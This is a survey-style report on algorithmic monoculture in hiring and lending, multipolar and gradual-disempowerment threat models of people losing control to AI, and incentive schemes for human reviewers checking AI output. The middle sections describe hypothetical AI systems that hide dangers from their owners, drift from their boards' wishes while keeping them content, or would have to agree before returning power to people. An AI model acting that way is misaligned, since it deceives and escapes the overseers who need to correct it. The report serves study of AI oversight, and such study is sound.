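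In Peng and Garg's model (*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, 2023), employers make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant with ten independent scores has ten chances to clear the cutoff, rather than the single chance that a shared score gives. Far more people would clear the same cutoff somewhere, so employers have to raise it until acceptances match the available jobs. As an extreme case, suppose scores are pure chance and there are jobs for half the applicants. Employers sharing one score could make offers to the top half of their list, but with ten separate scores, each employer could make offers only to the top 6.7 per cent of its own list.

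Whether employers share one score or use independent scores affects who goes without a job, but not how many people do. With many employers and independent scores, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each score is inaccurate, because a strong applicant's highest score nearly always beats a weak applicant's. This holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck and selection becomes close to random. With a shared score, some good applicants miss out however many employers there are.

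Successful applicants are nevertheless happier under a shared score. Anyone who clears the cutoff clears it everywhere and can take their first choice, whereas under separate scores many people get offers only from employers they like less. Separate scores also give an advantage to people who can send many applications, which a shared score removes because every application gets the same result.

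Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to loans, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This is less convincing than the argument about jobs. A lender with money left over might accept weaker applicants, but it has no reason to if it expects to lose money on them. Lenders can also often raise more funds if more creditworthy customers apply. The ten-lender example therefore holds when lenders keep a fixed standard and can finance everyone who meets it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a fixed standard would have this effect in hiring, but they object that it implies there are more jobs when employers use different tools.

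A fixed total can also be divided very unequally between groups. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) studies college admissions in which colleges agree more closely about applicants from one group than about those from another. Applicants from the first group are more likely to go without places, even if every college's own ranking represents both groups fairly. As an extreme case, suppose again that ten employers have jobs for half the applicants and that scores are random. Half the applicants have one score that all ten employers use, and the other half have a separate score at each employer. Only about one in six of the first half would find a job, compared with five in six of the others, even though an audit of any single employer would find nothing wrong.

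Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared tool could make it either more or less likely that a whole group misses out, depending on how biased the available tools are. This is correct but incomplete, because the result on college admissions holds even when no ranking is biased. It requires only that the rankings agree more about one group than about another. An employer could create such a difference by accident if it and its competitors got most of their information about one group from a single database.

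### An upper limit on the loss

Losses that are small in a few examples could still be large in other cases. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) prove a limit on these losses for a more general version of the hiring model, with any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (A different Kleinberg, Jon, co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Welfare is the total value of the people hired, and the proof assumes that nobody's value is negative.

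The price of anarchy is at most 2 if every ranking is more often right than wrong about each pair of applicants. More precisely, when everyone else's position is fixed, the better applicant in the pair must be at least as likely to get the higher of the two remaining positions as the lower one. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so do rankings based on scores with independent, bell-shaped errors.

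The proof compares an equilibrium to the best possible arrangement, with firms hiring in the same order in both. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, either an earlier firm has already hired the person this firm would hire in the best arrangement, or that person is still available.

If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, then the equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare, because they all have jobs in it.

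Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half of the best possible welfare. If one firm alone switches to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement, then whenever its intended hire is still available, it gets that person or someone higher on its list. Anyone higher on the list is on average at least as good, because the ranking is more often right than wrong. The same is true of every other firm if it alone switches, and the gains from these separate hires add up to more than half of the best possible welfare. No firm can profit by switching from an equilibrium, so the firms already get at least that much.

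A limit of 2 on the price of anarchy still allows firms to lose half the welfare, for example by hiring people worth 500 in total when they could have hired people worth 1,000. Losses can't exceed that, and typical losses may be far smaller. In the three-applicant example, the best total is 125.35, which occurs when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter. The equilibrium total is 123.72, so the price of anarchy is only 1.013.

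Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to 2. Among a huge number of applicants, only two have any value, and one is worth slightly more than the other. The firms can choose between two shared rankings. The first always puts the best applicant at the top and everyone else in random order, and the second puts both valuable applicants near the top. Every firm chooses the first ranking, hoping to hire first, and they almost always miss the other valuable applicant. If they had all used the second ranking, they would have hired both. The loss comes from choosing the wrong tool rather than from sharing one, since the firms also share a tool in the best arrangement.

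The guarantee weakens if rankings systematically put worse applicants above better ones, for example because of bias against a group. If rankings can be twice as likely to put a pair in the wrong order as in the right one, the limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on such errors, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In an example that the paper calls unrealistic, ten firms hire people worth 10 in total when they could have hired people worth about 55.

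Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that shared tools do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like this, but their measure leaves out two important harms. It counts what hires are worth to firms, so it includes no loss for an applicant rejected by every firm if someone equally good gets the job. It also compares the equilibrium only with the best use of rankings that still exist. If firms dismiss their recruiters after years of using the algorithm, independent rankings disappear from the comparison, and the price of anarchy may fall even though hiring has become worse.

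### Remedies and who would adopt them

A regulator could require firms to use different tools. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proposal by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a sector. This has a cost if the alternatives are less accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), a model of software that advises on fertiliser use, gives a threshold at which variety is worth this cost. With many users and two tools whose errors are unrelated, moving some users to the less accurate tool pays if

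λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁).

Here r₁ and r₂ measure the errors of the better and worse tool, ρ is how strongly users of the same tool err together, and λ is the extra weight society gives to shared errors. If the worse tool's error measure is 10 per cent higher and ρ is 0.5, society benefits from having some users on the worse tool once λ exceeds 0.1. At a λ of 1, about 43 per cent of users should have it. If the two tools tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit of using both shrinks and can disappear.

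Nobody would volunteer to be among the 43 per cent, so variety requires a rule or a payment. In the hiring example, a fee of 1 per hire for using the algorithm would be enough. A firm whose rival has a recruiter would pay the fee, because the algorithm improves its hire by 1.87. A firm whose rival already uses the algorithm would gain only 0.46 from it and would keep its recruiter. With one firm using the algorithm and the other a recruiter, the total is 125.35, the highest possible, while a ban on the algorithm would leave it at 124.15. The vendor would lose half its customers and would probably oppose the fee. The fee would also be hard to set, since one above 1.87 would have the same effect as a ban.

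Competition might produce some variety without any rule requiring it. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a firm whose competitors all rely on one tool can profit by finding good applicants whom that tool overlooks. This incentive exists, but not in the cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified, where a firm loses by switching from the tool back to its recruiter.

Randomising close decisions would let firms keep the same tool without all refusing the same people. If each of the ten lenders tossed a coin for applicants close to the cutoff, the chance that all ten would refuse a given applicant would be 1 in 1,024. But unsound applicants near the cutoff would also almost certainly get a loan from someone, so the effect would be much like lowering the standard across the whole market. Randomising would also not help sound applicants whom the tool places far below the cutoff.

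In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries mainly on grounds of fairness. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it, even if someone else ends up with it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this applies to jobs when some applicants are better qualified than others, because fairness might require choosing the person with the strongest claim. Their objection is weaker for close decisions, where the tool cannot reliably rank the claims.

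Lotteries also help firms learn. A firm that always follows its tool never learns how the people it refused would have performed, so an early mistake about a good applicant can last indefinitely. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to shared tools. In their simulations of repeated choices between two options, one group that pooled everything it knew was less likely than groups that learned separately to generate enough information to identify the better option. Large platforms already experiment to some extent because they benefit from what they learn. A small lender has less reason to experiment, since it bears the cost of a bad loan while competitors using the same tool may also benefit from what it learns.

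A vendor could instead combine many models into one, called an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 applicants in which each firm had its own imperfect estimate of every applicant's value. Firms made better hires when they all used the average of these estimates than when each used its own, and they did worst when they all used one ordinary estimate. A shared tool therefore need not be worse than a variety of tools. An ensemble should make fewer mistakes, but those it makes still affect the same people at every firm.

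Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building such an ensemble may be impractical, because someone would have to collect the separate judgements that the algorithm was supposed to replace. A firm whose private estimates help it find overlooked applicants also has little incentive to share them with a tool that its rivals use, because it would lose its advantage. A vendor can more easily combine several of its own models, but it gains little if they learned from the same data and make similar mistakes.

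Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, look for ways to train several accurate models from one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same person. The right method depends on why a model fails. If a mistake comes from the randomness in training, training again on the same data can help. They prove that the chance of every model failing falls exponentially with the number of models if the training algorithm, with its random settings fixed, usually produces the same model from different samples.

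Retraining a model on the same data will not fix a mistake that comes from the data. Training several models on separate samples can help. If a model trained on one sample has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a particular person, three models trained on independent samples of the same size have a 0.8 per cent chance of all misjudging them, but they need three times as much data. Even large datasets can miss a small group entirely. If a group of sound borrowers makes up one in a thousand people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7 per cent chance.

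Extra data of this kind mainly protects borrowers. A lender that already has an accurate model gains little when other lenders' models make different mistakes, so it has little reason to pay. A vendor that serves many lenders is better placed to do the work, but a regulator would probably need to measure how often the vendor's customers all refuse the same creditworthy applicant and charge the vendor for those cases.

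Employers have a stronger incentive to avoid pursuing the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that rank applicants by the same score and can interview only a limited number of people. If ten firms each have one interview and all invite the top applicant, they make at most one hire, whereas they could make up to ten by inviting different people. This is an exception to the argument that a shared tool does not change how many people go without jobs, because some jobs stay empty.

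Firms that anticipate competition for the same applicants spread out their interviews. One might interview applicants in the top tenth and the third tenth but skip those in between, where it expects too many rivals. When there are many firms with few interviews each, the equilibrium is almost as good as central planning, with a price of anarchy close to 1. But a firm needs to know how many others are interviewing each applicant, and Baek and colleagues find that even in a simple case it would need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own hiring record. The hiring platform has this information and could publish it, which would help firms fill more jobs and make the platform more useful to them. Publishing it may work less well if firms delegate the choice of interviews to AI agents. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that language models in coordination experiments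 kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing.

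## Arguments that harm can arise without any faulty system

An AI system can do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to an outcome that every user regrets. Economists have worked this out for particular markets, such as hiring. Other researchers argue that it could happen to a whole society, and that people could lose control of their economy and government without any single system going wrong. They rely on arguments, invented stories and formal models, not observations.

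### From one delegation to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution acting as a unit, gives a task to one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions give tasks to many systems. Much of the technical research on catastrophic risk had focused on the single/single case, where a person needs to understand the system, instruct it and regain control if it fails.

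Critch and Krueger expect success with one system to lead quickly to many. Outsiders will want some control over a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, while rivals have good reason to build their own. A method that lets one person direct one system safely therefore doesn't determine what happens when millions of people use it at once.

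The two authors do not predict whether people would manage this well. As a reason for hope, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a reason for concern, they cite the flash crash of 2010, in which competing traders' programs interacted in ways nobody had planned. They conclude, as a value judgement, that researchers should prepare for multi/multi delegation before society needs the solutions.

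The claim that many obedient systems can harm everyone needs four premises:

1. Each user gains by handing over one more decision, whatever other users do.
2. Each of these steps imposes a cost on other people.
3. For every user, the costs imposed by everyone else's steps are larger than the gain from their own.
4. No rule or binding agreement limits how far users go.

If all four premises are true, users face an ordinary social dilemma even though every system does what its user wants. The logic is sound, and the disagreement is over whether the last two premises would hold in a world with very capable AI.

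### Firms automated one function at a time

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which competing technology companies sell software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, and one of them develops software that can also do engineering. Within a few years, most of these companies' employees have left with generous retirement packages.

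Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can make a convincing legal case that the companies are harming consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

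Critch then gives two more versions that change who does what but end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the other, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with loose rules attract the automated companies until stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, robust because it continues when someone disrupts one participant, and agent-agnostic because it matters little which participant takes which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and anyone can lead. In the story, competitive pressure to produce more keeps the process going, since a company that refuses to automate loses its business to one that will. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and commented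 as tkgilbert, adds that the structure of the market explains such an outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough. (A system is aligned to the extent that it acts according to the values of those it serves.) He recommends both giving every participant a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure itself. Taxes and quotas on delegation would be ways to reduce that pressure.

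Critch wrote all the versions to end the same way, so they illustrate the idea of a robust process without testing it. They also leave out most of the individual decisions that lead from cheap goods to extinction, and his critics focused on this omission.

### The reply that faithful systems would prevent it

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the systems in these stories betray their owners. A system that served a company's shareholders would warn them of the coming disaster and help them negotiate limits with other companies, whose owners would also want to survive. It would presumably be as good at this as at any other negotiation. If the shareholders starve while the factories keep running, then some system must have hidden the danger, ignored its instructions or kept resources that its owners wanted back, any of which is an alignment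 failure in the usual sense.

Christiano also doubted that competition would force owners to choose between staying in business and staying alive, because looking after people would cost very little in a rich automated economy. He estimated that an investor who saved 95 per cent of their income while most others saved 99 per cent would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is only about 31 per cent if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate.

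Another participant, Carl Shulman, argued that a handful of governments could step in, since they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die, they would be few enough to reach a deal and powerful enough to enforce it. He accepted that this might fail if AI let small firms or countries match the leading powers first.

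Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but they fail to agree on this, partly because of antitrust law. In 2021 Critch put the chance of a race like this between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

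Christiano considers a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want. His disagreement with Critch is therefore partly about what "aligned" means. Critch's chief executive is aligned if the word means following the board's latest instructions, but not if it means being faithful in the long run.

### What would decide between them

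How much time and business a firm loses by keeping its system faithful is a factual question. Hardly any firm would gain by skipping the check if directors can review an automated company's plans in two days a year, but many would skip it if checking means losing most deals to faster rivals. Nobody in the discussion offered a measurement, and the answer probably differs between a bank's trading desk and a building company.

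Researchers also need evidence on whether systems that represent rivals can reach agreements that hold. Warnings alone are not enough, since every manager in the Layoff Trap model foresees the damage and automates anyway. Christiano conceded that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining. Experiments could give AI agents to competing owners, let the agents negotiate, and measure how much of the joint gain they secure. Even if the agents did well, it would still be unclear which agreements between competitors a court would allow.

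How the harm is spread matters most for small decisions. Christiano's reply is strongest against the extinction story, because every owner has an overwhelming reason to listen and a few governments could act for everyone. It is much weaker when a delegation saves its user 1 euro and costs 1,000 strangers 0.2 cents each. The strangers' AI agents could offer the user 1.50 euros to stop, at 0.15 cents per person, and everyone would gain. But each stranger would gain more by letting the other 999 pay, and a faithful agent would tell its owner so.

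The reply also applies only to the people a system serves. A system loyal to a company's shareholders need not be loyal to the staff it replaces or the applicants it rejects. Christiano acknowledged that the economy serves some people better than others, but he treated this as separate from Critch's complaint about owners losing control of their own companies. For externalities, this unequal service is the central complaint, because systems can harm outsiders even when none of them fails its owner.

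*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model in which better service to each user can leave everyone worse off. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so the shared knowledge shrinks. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a summary of the research, moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit.

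An honest warning would do little, because one person's studying barely changes what a whole community knows. Making the advice more accurate would not solve the problem either, because past a certain point greater accuracy makes the problem worse. This is a theoretical working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. It is unknown how close real AI tools are to that point.

In some settings, restricting which actions are available may be enough to prevent harm. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied a game-theory model of an electricity grid. They found that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough players used it, nothing restricted their actions and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. A grid operator can restrict what participants do without knowing whether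 a person or a program made the decision.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger later helped to write, applies similar reasoning to whole institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People also have formal means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but much of the force of these means comes from people's ability to withhold labour, consent and participation. AI could weaken this ability one replacement at a time, without anyone intending the overall result.

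Firms have to offer wages and tolerable conditions because they need staff, and they make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. A firm that replaces its accountants with machines loses nothing it values. When most firms do the same, workers have less bargaining power and account for a smaller share of spending, so firms shift production towards what the machines' owners want. In the demand-loss model, the fall in spending hurts firms, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with ordinary people's loss of influence.

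States depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. If a government raises 70 of every 100 euros of revenue from people's work, it loses 7 euros when a tenth of workers strike or emigrate. If AI companies' profits come to supply most of the revenue and only 20 euros still come from work, the same protest costs it 2 euros. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government has to consider this before giving an unpopular one. Each ministry that automates its paperwork may serve the public faster, but it also removes some of the people who could refuse.

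Culture depends on people to create, choose and pass on stories, beliefs and habits. Customs that badly harm those who follow them tend to spread slowly, because their followers suffer and others notice. If AI systems write much of what people read and become companions to many of them, ideas can spread by holding attention or serving a company's interests, even when they do their audience no good. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice instead of a friend may get better advice, but the two friends get slightly less practice at confiding in and helping each other.

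These changes can reinforce each other. Voters normally restrain companies through law, and journalists and campaigners restrain governments. If people lose influence in all three areas at once, they can't easily use one to correct the others. Richer companies can buy more political influence, and companies that shape culture may make people less inclined to object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent this, since a system that faithfully served a ministry or a company would pursue that institution's goals.

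*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the model but disputes its starting conditions. Those conditions are demanding, since AI would have to become an adequate and cheap substitute for people in most of the roles that give them leverage, and institutions would have to be free to neglect people they no longer needed. Most US firms that use AI still use it only to augment tasks.

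Law can also protect people whose labour nobody needs. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, but they are a poor guide to a society in which hardly anyone works, because they live among workers who still have leverage and expect to retire themselves. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing much labour. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, while several oil monarchies give their citizens little say. This suggests that institutions built early can survive the loss of leverage, but the evidence is inconclusive because it comes from a handful of countries that still need human officials and soldiers.

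Christiano's reply applies here too. Citizens with faithful AI advisers might notice the decline early and vote for limits while their votes still mattered. But they would have to act before they felt much harm and oppose changes that each looked like an improvement.

### Measuring who can still decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the US research institute RAND, proposes a way to detect such a decline using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a question if they all agree, and it is minimal if it would lose this power when any member left. The report recommends tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

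A committee of five that decides by majority shows why membership matters. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
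| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third replacement differs from the others because it ends people's power to decide by themselves and allows the AI members to decide without them. The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change, so those figures alone would not reveal this shift. The average number of people in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with each replacement, which suggests a steady decline and does not distinguish the third replacement from the rest.

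Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Organisations can remove people from decisions, share decisions with AI systems, or let AI choose which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls control of the options the most subtle of these, because people do not know what the system left out. If software narrows 200 possible hospital sites to three, a committee may vote freely on those three without learning that a better site existed.

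The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that, in general social choice theory, the winning coalitions are then exactly that group and any larger group that contains it. If the group has one member, that member is a dictator. The definition is an imperfect test for the loss of human control. A jury of twelve people that must be unanimous also has a single minimal coalition, while the committee of five AI systems has ten, although people have no say in it. A monitor would also need the record of who belongs to each coalition.

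Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive and complicated. The end state comes from the formal model, but these three reasons are separate arguments.

For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions. They propose no universal number because the right level depends on what makes decisions in each area legitimate and reversible. In the committee with three AI members, requiring every winning majority to include two people would give each of the two remaining people a veto. This would prevent the AI members from deciding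 alone, but the two people would still need an AI member's vote to pass anything.

A threshold of this kind is a quota on delegation, and it has the weakness that Critch's boards discovered. A firm that adopts it voluntarily makes decisions more slowly while its rivals do not, so the rule would have to bind competitors too. People could also comply on paper by approving whatever the system recommends. Boudreaux suggests monitoring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how widely the AI's authority extends. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is reading them. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

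## Experiments with people who delegate decisions or check them

As an AI system's mistakes become rarer, a reviewer has less to gain from looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluded in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the more reliable the system is, the more an employer must pay to keep a person checking it properly. Experimenters have since paid people to check AI advice, and have observed what people do when they can hand a task entirely to a machine.

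### Why reliable AI makes checking expensive

Suppose that checking an item takes effort that a worker values at 1 dollar, and that a check always reveals any error. The employer pays a bonus for each error found. If the AI gets 10 per cent of items wrong, the bonus must be at least 10 dollars to make checking worth the effort. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it must be at least 1,000 dollars.

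A bonus of 1,000 dollars for each AI error a worker catches would cost the employer an average of 1 dollar per item, because the employer would pay it on only one item in a thousand. But a worker who checks 50 items a day would wait an average of 20 working days for a bonus, and few people would accept such terms. The employer would also need a record of what the AI proposed and proof that it was wrong.

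Bastani and Cachon's contract is different and much more expensive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes it as a payment for accurate finished work, whether the worker or the AI made it accurate. If the AI errs on 0.1 per cent of items, a worker who approves everything unread still earns the payment on 99.9 per cent of them. Checking raises this to 100 per cent, so the employer must pay 1,000 dollars per accurate item to make a dollar of checking effort worthwhile. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 10 dollars per item would be enough. Fining workers 1,000 dollars for each missed error would be far cheaper, but few workers could pay, and the model rules out negative pay.

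Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay rule based only on accuracy, the expected payment must rise as the AI's error rate, p, falls. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For other rules, including random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers, the proven minimum is weaker and grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When errors fall from 10 to 0.1 per cent, 1/p grows a hundredfold and its logarithm triples.

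The gap between those two results leaves some room for better contracts. In the dollar example, an employer could offer 1,582 dollars for a batch of 1,000 items, or about 1.58 dollars per item, payable only if every item is correct. A worker who checked nothing would have a 37 per cent chance of collecting, so this payment is just large enough to make checking everything worthwhile. But one missed error would cost the worker the whole payment. If the error rate fell to one in a million, the same batch would again cost about 1,000 dollars per item.

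Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, lists three ways a rational employer might respond. It could delay adopting the better system, accept occasional failures and stop checking, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The second response is worrying when errors harm outsiders. Suppose each error costs the firm 500 dollars and other people 5,000. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check saves the firm 50 cents on average and society 5.50 dollars. The firm would not pay 1 dollar for a check even if it could watch its staff constantly, so paying reviewers better cannot replace making the firm liable for the harm.

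### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors among the items reviewers check and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5 per cent of items contain a planted error, a bonus of about 20 dollars is enough to make checking worthwhile, however reliable the AI is. The bonuses cost about 1 dollar per item on average, compared with about 1,000 dollars per item when the employer pays for accurate output. The employer must also pay for preparing the errors and for the time spent on items whose answers it already knows. Planting errors saves no money on average compared with paying a bonus for genuine errors, but reviewers earn smaller bonuses regularly instead of a large one rarely.

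An ordinary spot check on items with known answers rarely catches idle reviewers, because the AI gets nearly all of those items right. To catch them, an employer has to plant items on which the AI's output is wrong, either by altering correct output or by reusing genuine mistakes that reviewers caught in the past. Reused mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but a very reliable system makes few mistakes to reuse. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

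In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues estimate that their full method, which also chooses which items to send to people, costs roughly 70 to 80 per cent less than the alternatives for equally precise results. The tests were simulations with no actual reviewers. They assume a formula linking pay to effort, and assume that people cannot tell planted errors from ordinary items, although a reviewer with a second AI tool might be able to.

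Employers can also save money by learning where the AI fails. Suppose all the errors in the example fall in a recognisable 1 per cent of items, and the AI gets a tenth of those wrong. The overall error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the employer can pay 10 dollars per correct item in that group and let the rest through unchecked, at an average of 10 cents per item across all items. Bastani and Cachon's advice to managers follows the same logic, that a system with predictable weaknesses can be easier to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random.

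### Workers who misjudge the system

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who, unlike those in the contracting paradox, do not know exactly how good the AI is. Each worker has limited time and can either take on more projects or put more care into each one. When workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI always raises total output because they can safely take on more projects. Workers who overrate the AI take on too many, and over some range a larger system then produces worse results than a smaller one.

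Qi and Wang consider two remedies. The first is to correct workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when they overrate it. When they underrate it, correction may reduce profit, because their extra care partly makes up for their ignoring what the AI costs the firm. The second is to charge workers part of the cost of running the AI, so that they use it on fewer projects and take more care over each. If the AI is expensive, the firm has to bear more of the cost itself or workers will stop using it.

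Checking may also stop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. In the paper's illustrative settings, a worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's mistakes works by hand as long as this takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and above that point delegates everything unchecked. If the effort of working by hand rises from 1.3 to 1.5 units, the value of the work to the institution drops from 7.1 to 4.9, with no gradual decline to warn a manager.

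### Paying people to think before they accept advice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether a bonus for independent work reduces overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. They begin with a rational person who dislikes effort. This person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ/(γ + β).

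The two probabilities are the chances of being right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and the effort of thinking is equivalent to losing 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time should then accept advice from an AI that is right 64 per cent of the time. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each correct independent answer would remove this incentive to accept less accurate advice.

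The researchers recruited 180 US residents online and divided them equally between three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and could either accept the answer or move to another screen to choose their own. Participants could earn at most £1.80 from correct answers under every scheme.

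| | Standard pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, or 6p if solved alone | 3p, or 9p if solved alone on a bonus image |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
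| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but much of the change was on the wrong images. The targeted bonus cut acceptance by 9 percentage points on images where people do better than the AI, and by 21 points on images where the AI does better.

The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weak. Holstein and colleagues report a 1-point rise in accuracy as highly significant, but they give a standardised effect of only 0.09. With 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would normally produce a test statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. Their weighted test seems to treat the data as containing far more information than 120 people can provide. The 7-point gain on images where people do better is more promising, but it could also be chance for the same reason. The fall in acceptance is large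 enough to remain convincing despite this problem.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported more mental strain. They were slightly more accurate but completed fewer images. Multiplying images completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay, so an employer with a queue to clear would have paid for the bonus and got fewer correct decisions.

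Some participants also gamed the scheme by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer. Answers that matched the AI's after a participant chose to solve the image made up 45 per cent in the group with a bonus on every image, 32 per cent with the targeted bonus and 17 per cent under standard pay. Not all of these were gaming, since people working honestly will often agree with the AI, but several participants wrote that they had done it for the money. A bonus for choosing to solve an image can reward people who only appear to work independently. Planted errors are harder to exploit because copying the AI's answer loses the bonus.

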